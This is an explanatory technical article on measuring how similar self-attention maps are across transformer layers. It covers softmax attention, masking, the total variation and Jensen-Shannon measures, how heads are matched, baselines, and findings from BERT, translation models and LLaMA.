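# How similar self-attention maps are across the layers of a transformer, and what their differences show about learned dependencies

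## Attention maps, heads and layers

Self-attention moves information between the words of a text inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. For each word, a self-attention layer computes how much every other word should contribute to that word's updated representation. The resulting table of weights is an attention map. A transformer stacks many such layers, and each computes its own maps. Since 2019, researchers have compared the maps of different layers, some to save computation that looks repeated and others to find out whether the maps follow grammar and meaning.

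The short sentence "The keys to the cabinet are lost" is enough to show what they compare. It adapts an example of subject-verb agreement from *Transformers*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025). A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word counts as one token, so the sentence has seven. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that also carries information about the token's position. Without that information, a head with no mask could not distinguish word orders. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a monograph on the mathematics, proves that shuffling the input would only shuffle the output in the same way.

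### One head, one row

The unit that produces a map is the attention head. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for the token that the head is updating, the keys for the tokens it compares with that one, and the values for what those tokens pass on. With *d* for the length of the query and key vectors, the computation for position *i* runs:

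score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

The second line is the softmax function. Take the sixth token, "are", in a model where a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and let *d* be 64, so that √d is 8. These are toy numbers, not measurements from a model:

| Token | Query · key | Score | Exponential | Weight |
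|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.08 |
| keys | 24 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.61 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| cabinet | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.22 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The last column is the attention row of "are". Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. The score for "keys" is one point higher than the score for "cabinet", so its weight is about 2.7 times as large. Because the weights depend only on these differences, adding ten to every score in the row would not change them. Two heads can therefore have quite different scores and the same map.

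Dividing by √d keeps those differences moderate. Without it, the score for "keys" would be eight points higher than the score for "cabinet", and "keys" would get almost 3,000 times the weight. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They added the division because they suspected that large dot products leave softmax with almost no gradient, the signal a network learns from.

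The third line of the computation uses the row to take a weighted sum of the value vectors. Suppose one number in each value vector is +1 for a plural noun, −1 for a singular noun and 0 for anything else. For "are", that number in the weighted sum is 0.61 − 0.22 = 0.39. The result is positive, which indicates a plural, although "cabinet" reduces it. If the same number marked something else, such as whether the object fits in a pocket, the same row would move different information. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) make this point about heads in general. Which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it reads there and how it writes the result. An attention map records only which tokens the head reads from.

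Each row is a probability distribution because exponentials are positive and the division makes them add up to 1. The head uses this distribution to compute a weighted average, not to sample a token. Because the total is fixed, the weight on "keys" can rise only if the weight on other tokens falls. When no token is useful to the head, the weights must still add up to 1, and much of the weight often goes to the first token (an attention sink). Researchers can also compare rows with tools from information theory, chiefly Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two rows are identical.

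The rows for all seven tokens together form this head's attention map for the sentence, a 7 × 7 matrix. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) transposes all matrices in its pseudocode, so each column, rather than each row, is a distribution.

### The causal mask, encoders and decoders

A model learning to predict the next word must not have access to that word. During training, however, the whole sentence is present, and the query-key products cover every pair of tokens. The causal mask therefore replaces each token's scores for later tokens with −∞, whose exponential is 0, so every entry above the diagonal of the attention map becomes 0.

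Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head of every layer, for any text. The second row has two weights that sum to 1, so only one of them is free to vary, and row *i* has *i* − 1 free weights. In the seven-token map, the mask fixes 21 of the 49 entries at 0, and softmax fixes the top-left entry at 1. These 22 entries are the same in every layer, whatever the layers have learned. A comparison that averages over the rows of short texts therefore includes some similarity that has nothing to do with language.

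Not all transformers use the mask. The original transformer, built for translation, had a six-layer encoder that processed the source sentence without a mask and a six-layer decoder that generated the translation with one. The decoder also had encoder-decoder attention, in which the queries came from the decoder and the keys and values came from the encoder's output. The map of this attention is a rectangle, with a row for each word of the translation and a column for each word of the source.

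Many later models kept only the encoder or the decoder. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built an encoder in which every token can attend to every other, while OpenAI's GPT models, like most large language models since, are decoders. The main structural difference is the decoder's causal mask. Devlin and colleagues report that the smaller BERT and the first GPT otherwise have nearly identical architectures. A model that attends in both directions could find the next word indirectly through its layers, so BERT is instead trained to predict words hidden at random places in the text. This is called "masked" language modelling, though it involves no causal mask.

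In the example sentence, "are" and "keys" can attend to each other in an encoder, so the link between verb and subject may appear in either word's row or in both. In a decoder, the link can appear only in the row of "are", because "are" comes after "keys".

A decoder uses its output at each position to predict the next token. It therefore predicts "are" or "is" at the position of "cabinet", where information about "keys" would help. Attention from "are" to "keys" may still help to predict "lost", but it comes too late to affect agreement because "are" is already part of the input.

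### Many heads, many layers

Each row of a map has only one set of weights, so a head that used both the subject and the neighbouring word would have to blend them. Transformers therefore run several heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own three matrices and its own map. In one head, "are" may put most of its weight on "keys", and in another on "cabinet", the word just before it. The original model had eight heads per layer. Each used vectors of 64 numbers, while the full representation had 512, which kept the total computation close to that of one large head.

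A layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by another matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to computing each head's contribution separately and adding them up. The order of addition doesn't matter, so the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Head 3 of one layer has no built-in counterpart in the next, and anyone comparing two layers has to choose which heads to compare.

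What connects the layers is the residual stream, a running vector at each position. It starts as the token's initial vector, and every layer adds its output to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization, whose place varies between designs, the input to a layer is

x⁽ˡ⁾ = initial vector + outputs of layers 1 to l − 1

A layer consists of attention heads and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

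Each layer of a standard transformer computes its attention maps from its own input, with its own matrices. The fifth layer has no access to the attention weights that the fourth layer computed, only to the vectors in the residual stream. The design therefore does not copy maps from one layer to the next, but it does not require them to differ either, since the fifth layer's input is the fourth layer's input plus what the fourth layer added.

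The column labels on a higher layer's attention map name positions, but what the residual stream holds at a position may by then have little to do with the word that was there at the start. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting attention heads, describes a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the stream at the position of "a". The later head tends to link a place with something that does not fit it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

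The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for a single sentence. The larger one has 24 layers of 16 heads and produces 384. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the largest GPT-3 has 96 layers, and some recent models have more. Computing each map requires comparing every pair of tokens, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. If a layer could reuse the attention weights from the layer below, it would save a lot of computation on long texts.

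### Dependencies, and what to ask of the maps

A dependency is a relation between words that a model may use. It is syntactic when it comes from grammar. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" is nearer. Grammar also links the second "the" to "cabinet", and "to the cabinet" to "keys".

A semantic dependency concerns meaning. "Lost" describes the keys, not the cabinet. "Cabinet" helps establish that these keys open locks and aren't piano keys, much as "pond" settles the sense of "bank" in one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples. If the text continued "and I need them today", "them" would depend on "keys" for its referent. The same pair of words often has both kinds of dependency. For example, "keys" is the grammatical subject of "are lost" and also names the thing that is lost.

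An attention weight measures how much one position attends to another, but it doesn't identify the relation between them. The 0.61 in the toy row is equally consistent with a head that finds the subject of a verb, one that finds the nearest plural noun, and one that always attends four tokens back. All three rules pick the same word in this sentence, so distinguishing them requires other sentences.

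If "are" attends to its subject, "keys", in one layer, does it do so in the others, and what would either answer show? In *Sharing Attention Weights for Fast Transformer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2019), who wanted to speed up translation, expected attention weights to change little from layer to layer. They reasoned that the weights in some way reflect dependencies between words, and that a subject and its verb belong together however many layers the model has.

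That argument assumes that a layer attends to a word for as long as the relation to it holds, which may not be true. Once an early layer has copied the grammatical number of "keys" into the residual stream at "are", the information stays there unless a later layer removes it, and later layers can use it without attending to "keys" again. The attention weight could then drop to nearly zero while the model still relied on the dependency. Agreement between layers is just as hard to interpret. If "are" puts 0.61 of its attention on "keys" in two successive layers, the second layer may be repeating the work of the first, or it may be copying different information from "keys", such as what sort of object a key is. Two rows can also be almost identical because both put most of their weight on the first token, and that similarity is not evidence about how the model relates verbs to subjects.

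## How the difference between two layers is measured

Comparing two layers requires a numerical measure of how similar their attention rows are. Each layer has a row for every token in every head, so a study has to combine all the row comparisons into a single figure. How it combines them can change the result severalfold for the same model and text.

### Two rows

Suppose that a head in one layer divides its attention over three tokens as P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and a head in the next layer as Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The simplest measure of their difference is total variation distance (TV), half the sum of the absolute differences:

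TV(P, Q) = ½ Σⱼ |Pⱼ − Qⱼ| = ½ (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2

TV is the amount of attention that would have to move to turn one row into the other, here 0.2 from the first token to the other two. It is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that put their weight on entirely different tokens. TV also determines how accurately someone can guess which row a token was drawn from. If a fair coin toss decides whether to draw from P or Q, a guess using the best strategy is correct with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 60% for these rows.

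Many studies of attention use Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) instead. It builds on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σⱼ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ / Qⱼ)

KL depends on the order of the rows. In the example, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.085 and KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.092. It also becomes infinite if Q has a zero where P has any weight at all, which can happen when a computer rounds a tiny weight down to 0. JSD avoids both problems by comparing each row with the average of the two:

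M = ½ (P + Q)

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Here M is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The two KL terms are 0.0227 and 0.0211, and their mean is about 0.022. Because M is nonzero wherever P or Q is, neither term can be infinite. Lin (1991) introduced this family of measures in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* and pointed out that, unlike KL, they work for distributions with zeros in different places.

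JSD reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693, when the rows have no token in common. It can't be larger because, in the guessing game, JSD is the information that the token carries about the coin, and a coin toss contains only ln 2 nats of information, or one bit. Papers can report different values for the same pair of rows because conventions vary. Natural logarithms give JSD in nats, while base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with a maximum of 1 and a value of 0.032 for the example. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (Sason, 2014) adds the two KL terms without halving them, which gives 0.044, and the standard function in the Python library SciPy returns the square root, 0.148.

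Taking the square root of the JSD is useful because it gives a metric, as Endres and Schindelin (2003) showed in *A new metric for probability distributions*. The distance between two layers is therefore never greater than the sum of the distances through any layers in between. JSD itself lacks this property. If three successive layers have the rows (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), each step has a JSD of 0.216, but the JSD between the first and last rows is 0.693, more than the two steps together. Small JSDs between neighbouring layers can therefore lead to a much larger one between distant layers. Five steps with a JSD of 0.01 each have square roots of 0.1, so the first and last layers can be up to 0.5 apart on the square-root scale, which is a JSD of 0.25.

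Studies that report TV and studies that report JSD are still comparable, within limits. Corander, Remes and Koski (2021), in *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions*, give bounds that amount to

TV² / 2 ≤ JSD ≤ TV · ln 2

For a TV of 0.2, JSD can be anywhere from 0.020 to 0.139, depending on how the attention moves. The rows (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) have a JSD of 0.0201, which Sason shows is the lowest possible at this TV. The rows (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.2) have the same TV but reach the upper bound, because all of the first token's attention moves to a token that had none. JSD is much more sensitive than TV to tokens that lose all their attention.

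The bounds also hold for means over many rows, and for a given JSD they limit TV from both above and below. In *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard rows with a JSD below 0.05 as highly similar. A JSD of 0.05 corresponds to a TV between 0.07 and 0.32, so at that threshold almost a third of the attention could be on different tokens.

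Papers that report JSD may not all use the same formula. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares attention between language models of different sizes. Its printed formula for JSD is half the sum of KL(P ‖ Q) and KL(Q ‖ P), without the average row M. This is Jeffreys' divergence, which Sason shows has no upper limit even when TV is fixed. For P and Q it is 0.089, four times the JSD. The formula also adds up the rows of a map instead of averaging them, so its values grow with the length of the sentence and do not fit on a scale from 0 to 0.693.

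### Selected tokens

In some models, each layer attends to only a limited number of tokens, which a small module called an indexer selects. One layer might then reuse another's selection instead of making its own. For such reuse, whether the two layers would select the same tokens matters more than how each divides its attention among them.

Top-k overlap is the share of the *k* most attended tokens that two layers have in common. Two random selections of *k* tokens out of *n* overlap by *k*/*n* on average. If each layer selects 2,048 tokens, the overlap expected by chance is 25% in a text of 8,192 tokens and about 1% in a text of 200,000. An overlap of 30% is therefore only slightly above chance in the shorter text but far above it in the longer one.

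When a text has only *k* tokens, the *k* most attended tokens of any two layers overlap completely. Mu and colleagues list the five most attended tokens in the layers of LLaMA3-8B, a 32-layer language model from Meta, as further evidence that its layers are similar. One of their examples, "Once upon a time there", has exactly five tokens, so every layer's top five contains the same tokens, whatever its attention weights are.

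In practice, *k*/*n* is often too low a baseline, because layers may favor the same positions. Suppose two layers always select the latest 1,024 tokens and another 1,024 at random. In a text of 8,192 tokens, their selections would overlap by 57%, even though neither layer's selection depends on the text's content.

Top-five overlap also doesn't measure how much weight each token gets. Another of Mu and colleagues' examples has more than a thousand tokens, so the top five are a small fraction of them. Two neighbouring layers have the same top five, yet the weight on the first token, "Once", is 0.71 in one layer and 0.56 in the next, so the TV between the rows is at least 0.15. Conversely, if two rows both put 0.9 on the first token and spread the rest over different words, their top-five overlap could be as low as 20% with a TV of only 0.1.

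Attention-mass coverage, which takes the weights into account, is the share of one layer's attention that falls on the tokens another layer selected. In the example with "Once", the lower layer's top five tokens cover 0.71 of the upper layer's attention. These are also the upper layer's own top five, so no other five tokens would cover more, but "Once" alone accounts for 0.56 of the 0.71. A random selection of *k* of the *n* tokens covers *k*/*n* of the attention on average, however the attention is distributed. A selection that always includes the first token can cover far more, even if none of its other tokens match.

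Coverage depends on which layer selects the tokens and which layer's attention is measured. A layer that spreads its attention widely is harder to cover, even with its own top *k*, than one that concentrates it on a few tokens. Unlike top-*k* overlap, TV limits how much coverage can be lost. Sason defines TV as the largest difference between the total weights that two rows give to any set of tokens. If a layer puts 0.95 of its attention on the tokens it selected, and another layer's row differs from its row by a TV of 0.1, the other layer must put at least 0.85 on those tokens.

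### From rows to maps

The usual way to compare two maps is to average the distances between their corresponding rows. *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) defines the similarity of two maps as 1 minus the mean TV between their rows, and averages it over 10,000 inputs. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) averages JSD over all the words in a corpus. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) instead sums JSD over all tokens, in order to plot the 144 heads of the smaller BERT by their distance from one another. The sum ranks pairs of heads in the same order as the mean, but it grows with the amount of text.

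Some studies measure attention between words rather than tokens, so they have to merge the pieces of any word the model splits. Clark and colleagues add up the attention to a word's pieces and average the rows for those pieces. Every merged row still sums to 1, so JSD and TV still apply.

In a model with a causal mask, the short early rows of a map lower the average distance, and not only because the first row is the same in every head. Take two rows of length *i* that have nothing to do with each other, each drawn uniformly from all possible rows of that length. Their expected TV is

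(i − 1) / (2i − 1)

which is 0.33 for the second row, 0.46 for the seventh and close to 0.5 for long rows. Averaged over the whole map, it comes to 0.36 for a text of seven tokens and 0.50 for one of 512. Two unrelated heads would therefore appear more similar on "The keys to the cabinet are lost" than on a page of text. Researchers can leave out the early rows, or compare values only between texts of about the same length.

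A mean also doesn't show much about how the differences are distributed. In a passage of 100 tokens with five verbs, two maps could attend to entirely different tokens in the five verb rows and be identical in the other 95, and the mean JSD would be 0.035, which is below 0.05. That may be good enough for someone who wants to save computation, but someone who wants to know whether two layers link verbs to their subjects in the same way needs to compare the five verb rows.

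Mu and colleagues avoid the problem of short rows by measuring only the last token's row, which covers the whole text. A model also predicts the first word of its answer from this row. But in "The keys to the cabinet are lost", the last row belongs to "lost", so the comparison omits the row in which "are" may attend to "keys". Test prompts also often end in a fixed format. One of the maths problems in their examples seems to end in "A:", so they measure how the colon attends to the problem. That is much more relevant to how the model begins its answer than to how it relates the words of the problem to each other.

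### From maps to layers

The heads of different layers have "no natural alignment", as Bhojanapalli and colleagues put it, so every study needs a rule for choosing which maps to compare. Mu and colleagues tried four. The first averages all the heads of a layer into one map before comparing layers. The other three match individual heads by index (head 1 of one layer with head 1 of the other), at random, or by pairing each head with its most similar counterpart, which allows several heads to have the same partner.

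Averaging the heads first loses information. For example, suppose layer A has two heads with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that one attends only to the first token and the other only to the second, while both heads of layer B have the row (0.5, 0.5). The average row is (0.5, 0.5) in both layers, so the JSD between the averages is 0. But the JSD between any head of A and any head of B is 0.216 nats, almost a third of the maximum.

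Averaging first can never make two layers look more different than a one-to-one matching does. Let each layer have *H* heads with rows P₁ … P_H and Q₁ … Q_H, and let π be any rule that gives each head of the first layer its own partner in the second. Then

JSD(mean of all Pₕ, mean of all Qₕ) ≤ (1/H) Σₕ JSD(Pₕ, Q_π(h))

In the guessing game, suppose someone first picks one of the *H* matched pairs of heads at random, then tosses the coin to decide which head of the pair the token comes from. If the guesser knows which pair was picked, the right-hand side is the information the token gives about the toss, on average. If not, the guesser in effect has only the two average rows to go by, and the left-hand side is the information the token gives. Knowing the pair can't make the guess harder, so the left side is never larger than the right.

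This property is called joint convexity, and it holds for every divergence of the form Σⱼ Qⱼ φ(Pⱼ/Qⱼ) with a convex function φ. Corander and colleagues give the function for JSD, and TV has the same form, so the inequality holds for both. A layer's average does not depend on the order of its heads, so the left side of the inequality is the same for every π. It is therefore a lower bound whether heads are matched by index, at random or by the best possible one-to-one matching.

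The table gives worked examples for three pairs of layers, with two heads per layer. "Random" is the expected value over one-to-one matchings, and "best match" matches each head in layer A to its closest head in layer B.

| Heads of layer A | Heads of layer B | Average first | By index | Random | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
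| (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.216 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0 |

In the top row, the layers contain the same two heads in a different order, and matching by index gives the largest possible difference. In the bottom row, the best-match difference is 0 because both heads of A match the same head of B, so B's other head, which attends to the other token, does not affect the result. Matching from B to A would give 0.347. An unrestricted best match can therefore give a smaller difference than averaging first, and the result can depend on the direction of the comparison.

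Real models show differences of the same order. For neighbouring layers of LLaMA3-8B on maths problems, Mu and colleagues found a JSD below 0.05 when they averaged the heads first, about 0.2 when they matched heads by index, and below 0.1 in most layers when they used the best match. Random matching gave about the same result as matching by index, as expected if the head numbering is arbitrary. The value below 0.05 compares the layers' average maps, so individual heads may still differ considerably.

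Using the best match introduces its own bias, because a search among many candidates will find a fairly close one by luck. If the JSD between unrelated heads were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, a random partner would be 0.3 away on average, the closest of 12 candidates about 0.13 and the closest of 32 about 0.11. Models with more heads per layer would seem to have more similar layers for this reason alone. Bhojanapalli and colleagues and Wu and colleagues reduce this bias by choosing each head's partner once for the whole dataset instead of separately for each text.

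The reported similarity also depends on how a study summarizes the matches between heads. In their overview of all pairs of layers, Bhojanapalli and colleagues show only the most similar pair of heads for each two layers. With 12 heads per layer, that is the best of 144 pairs. A high value means that at least one head has a close counterpart, and the researchers conclude only that. For neighbouring layers, they also rank all the heads from least to most similar, which gives a better idea of how many heads in a layer have a counterpart in the one before.

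A one-to-one best match would better account for heads like the second head of B. Finding it is a standard assignment problem, which a computer solves quickly for a few dozen heads. Wu and colleagues instead compare two layers without pairing heads. They list every head's weights for every pair of words and apply centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when the two sets of heads, taken as a whole, vary in similar ways. But CKA treats attention weights as ordinary numbers, so it can't be read directly as a distance between distributions, as JSD and TV can.

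### Why queries and keys are poor evidence

Mu and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the queries and keys of neighbouring layers, and the attention scores computed from them. This measure is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It was close to 0 for queries and for keys, but close to 1 for the scores. They concluded that the layers keep similar attention patterns while their queries and keys capture different features.

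The low values do not support the second half of that conclusion. A score depends only on the product of a query and a key, and it stays the same if any invertible matrix R changes the queries while its inverse changes the keys:

(Rᵀq) · (R⁻¹k) = qᵀ R R⁻¹ k = q · k

If q = (1, 0) and k = (2, 1), their dot product is 2. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 2). The dot product is still 2, but each vector is now perpendicular to its original, so the cosine similarity between the old and new versions is 0. Two layers could therefore compute the same attention scores for every text even though the cosine similarity between their queries, and between their keys, is 0. Nothing in training makes both layers settle on the same version. LLaMA models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which rules out some shared transformations of queries and keys,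 but not a 90-degree rotation like this one.

The same applies to value vectors, because the output matrix can undo any such change. To find out whether two heads write different information into the residual stream, one has to compare the vectors that the output matrix produces.

Cosine similarity between scores has a different weakness. Adding a constant to every score in a row can push the similarity towards 1, although it doesn't change the attention weights. For example, the scores (10, 13) and (13, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but after softmax one head puts 95% of its attention on the second token and the other puts 95% on the first, a TV of 0.9. Comparing the weights instead of the scores avoids both problems.

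### Baselines

A JSD of 0.05 between two layers can be interpreted only by comparing it with the JSD between unrelated maps, computed with the same text length and head alignment. Mu and colleagues compared each layer's attention on one sentence with each layer's attention on a different sentence with the same number of tokens. They found much larger differences than between neighbouring layers on the same sentence. This baseline shows how much of the similarity comes from position alone. If two layers attended only to the first token and the last few, regardless of what those tokens were, their maps for different sentences would be almost as similar as their maps for the same sentence.

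Gao and colleagues set a reference point for small differences by comparing two versions of the language model Vicuna that had the same structure, size and training data and differed only in small details of training. They treat any difference below the value they measured as small. Studies of layers rarely have such a reference point, so readers have to judge for themselves how much two nearly equivalent sets of heads would differ.

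Random heads seem an obvious source of unrelated maps. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that if two heads have independent random query and key matrices with a mean of zero, the expected squared difference between their scores is twice the expected squared score, so the scores are uncorrelated even if both heads receive the same input. They take this as evidence that similarity between layers does not come from the transformer's design.

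However, the proof concerns scores before softmax, and small scores produce similar maps even when they are uncorrelated. If the scores in two long rows are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, softmax makes both rows nearly uniform, and the expected TV between them is about 0.17. By Bhojanapalli and colleagues' measure, that is a similarity of 0.83. Untrained networks usually start with small weights, so their layers may have very similar maps because each layer spreads its attention almost evenly. A comparison with an untrained model should therefore also report how evenly that model spreads its attention.

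Related studies have also examined untrained models. Wu and colleagues compared the vectors in the layers of randomly initialized models, though not their attention maps, and found high similarity within each model. They suggest that random layers may mostly pass their input on. As a baseline for recovering grammar, Clark and colleagues used the attention maps of a BERT that kept its trained word and position vectors but had random weights elsewhere. A small classifier given these maps and separate word vectors found the correct grammatical head for 30% of words, compared with 77% when it used the trained model's maps instead.

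Bhojanapalli and colleagues also trained a six-layer BERT on random data and compared it with one trained on Wikipedia. The model trained on random data is a better control than an untrained model, because training could have moved its attention weights away from their starting point. They measured how similar each model's layers were on both Wikipedia text and random input. The model trained on Wikipedia had more similar layers on both kinds of input, so the similarity depended more on the training data than on the input.

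## How similar the maps are, from translation models to large language models

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues compared the layers of a translation model to test their conjecture that attention follows dependencies between words. They reasoned that a subject and its verb correlate well in every layer, while a subject and an adverbial, such as "yesterday", may have little effect on each other in any layer. If that is right, strong links stay strong from one layer to the next, weak links stay weak, and the attention maps change little with depth.

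### A translation model

Their model had the original transformer's six-layer encoder and decoder, with eight heads per layer. They trained it on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, computed the JSD between heads with the same index in different layers, and averaged the results. In self-attention, layers 2 to 6 had almost the same weights, while layer 1 differed. Encoder-decoder attention varied more, with similarity mostly limited to two or three neighbouring layers. Its keys and values come from the same encoder output in every layer, so sharing that input was not enough to make the maps alike.

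Xiao and colleagues present these results as a heat map, without a number for each pair of layers, but their rule for deciding which layers could share weights gives some idea of the scale. They define similarity as ln 2 minus the JSD, so their values are in nats, and the best thresholds for self-attention were between 0.3 and 0.4. A group of layers could therefore pass with a mean JSD of 0.29 at the stricter threshold or 0.39 at the looser one. At a JSD of 0.29, the TV is at least 0.42. The differences between layers 2 to 6 may have been much smaller, but this study allows "similar" layers to differ by far more than the 0.05 that Mu and colleagues use.

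The result for layers 2 to 6 is harder to explain because heads were matched by index. Head numbers are arbitrary, so this amounts to matching heads at random, and a low JSD means that almost any head in one layer is close to almost any head in the next. The heads within a layer must then also be close to one another. If two heads in layer 3 each have a JSD of 0.05 from the same head in layer 4, the JSD between them can't exceed 0.2, because the square root of JSD obeys the triangle inequality. Unless training happened to line up the numbering, the eight heads in each of these layers must have had broadly similar maps.

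This result only weakly supports the conjecture about subjects and verbs. If one head in layer 3 specialized in finding subjects, matching heads by index would compare it with a head in layer 4 that had no particular reason to do the same. The average also covers every word of the sentence, and only a few rows belong to verbs. The result fits the conjecture, but we would also expect it if all the heads attended mainly to nearby words. Layer 1 does not fit the strict form of the conjecture, since the subject and the verb are already present in its input.

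### BERT and a vision transformer

In Clark and colleagues' 2019 plot of BERT's 144 heads, heads from the same layer were often near one another. Some clusters consisted of heads that behaved similarly, such as by attending to the next word. A two-dimensional plot can't exactly preserve the distances between all 10,296 pairs of heads, so it is better evidence for clusters than for how far one layer is from the next.

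The researchers were surprised that heads within a layer were so similar, because earlier work on translation had improved transformers by encouraging heads to differ. They suggest that the cause might be attention dropout, which sets some attention weights to zero at random during training. A second head with a similar map could make up for what the first one loses.

Wu and colleagues extended the comparison to pairs of models in 2020. They ran several versions of BERT, GPT and XLNet, among others, on the same newspaper sentences. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, changed attention more in higher layers than in lower ones. The vectors that layers produce were most similar in neighbouring layers, but they were also similar in layers at the same relative depth in the 12-layer and 24-layer BERT. This suggests that what a layer computes depends partly on its relative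 depth, and not only on its number.

The first detailed figures for single heads come from Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who used Wikipedia texts to compare each head of the 24-layer BERT with its closest counterpart in the layer before. They measured similarity as 1 minus the mean total variation distance (TV). The most similar of a layer's 16 heads scored around 0.8, the fifth least similar around 0.6, and the least similar below 0.5. So 12 of the 16 heads differed from their closest counterparts by a mean TV of about 0.4 or less.

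The researchers call 0.6 a high similarity and conclude that most heads compute much the same attention as heads in the previous layer. But a similarity of 0.6 means a TV of 0.4, so two-fifths of the attention is on different tokens. The JSD is then at least 0.08, so these heads would not count as highly similar by Mu and colleagues' threshold of 0.05. The least similar head shares less than half of its attention with any of the 16 heads in the previous layer, and the researchers accept that some heads compute something new.

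They also measured a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Its 12 layers were more alike than those of either BERT model. Images have no grammar, so layers can evidently have similar maps without it. However, the vision transformer and the BERT models differ in their data and training, so the comparison does not show how much grammar contributes to the similarity in a language model.

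### Large language models

Mu and colleagues made the broadest of these measurements. They tested Meta's LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA3-70B and Google's Gemma-7B on 100 texts from each of four tasks. Inputs were about 40 tokens long for questions about everyday physics and for translating short sentences, about 120 for judging whether two passages refer to the same event, and about 450 for school maths problems.

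With attention averaged over each layer's heads, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) was around 0.1 or less for most pairs of layers, and below 0.05 for neighbouring layers. These results cover only the last token's row of each map. A JSD of 0.1 means that the total variation distance is between 0.14 and 0.45.

Most distant layers differ only about twice as much as neighbouring ones, even though thirty steps with a JSD of 0.05 each would be more than enough to move a row's attention to an entirely different set of tokens. The changes from layer to layer must therefore largely cancel out. The average map seems to vary around a common pattern instead of moving steadily away from it.

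Mu and colleagues' list of the most attended tokens in LLaMA3-8B shows much of that pattern. The table gives the attention weight on the first token in three of their examples, for some of the 32 layers, numbered from 1.

| Layer | Text of 5 tokens | Text of 37 tokens | Text of 702 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 or less | 0.02 or less |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
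| 8 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 17 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 26 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The biggest change comes between layers 2 and 3, where the first token goes from receiving almost no attention to receiving most of it. The list includes every token of the shortest text, "Once upon a time there", so the JSD for this step can be calculated. It is about 0.5 nats, almost three-quarters of the maximum, compared with less than 0.01 between layers 3 and 4. The rule that neighbouring layers differ by less than 0.05 therefore has at least one large exception.

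Mu and colleagues identify two groups of layers in LLaMA3-8B that differ from the rest: layers 1 and 2, and layers 11 to 14. When discussing the listed tokens, they extend the second group to layer 17. These middle layers can differ widely from later ones. On the longest text in the table, layer 14 puts 0.17 of its attention on the first token and layer 26 puts 0.79, so the TV between them is at least 0.62 and the JSD at least 0.2.

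The researchers describe the outlying layers as consistent with their own neighbours. That description fits the middle group better than it fits the first two layers. In the longest text, layer 2 puts 0.72 of its attention on two tokens near the beginning, one of them a comma. Layer 1 puts at most 0.04 on those tokens, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two layers is at least 0.68. The TV is at least 0.58 in the 37-token text, but only about 0.27 in the five-token text.

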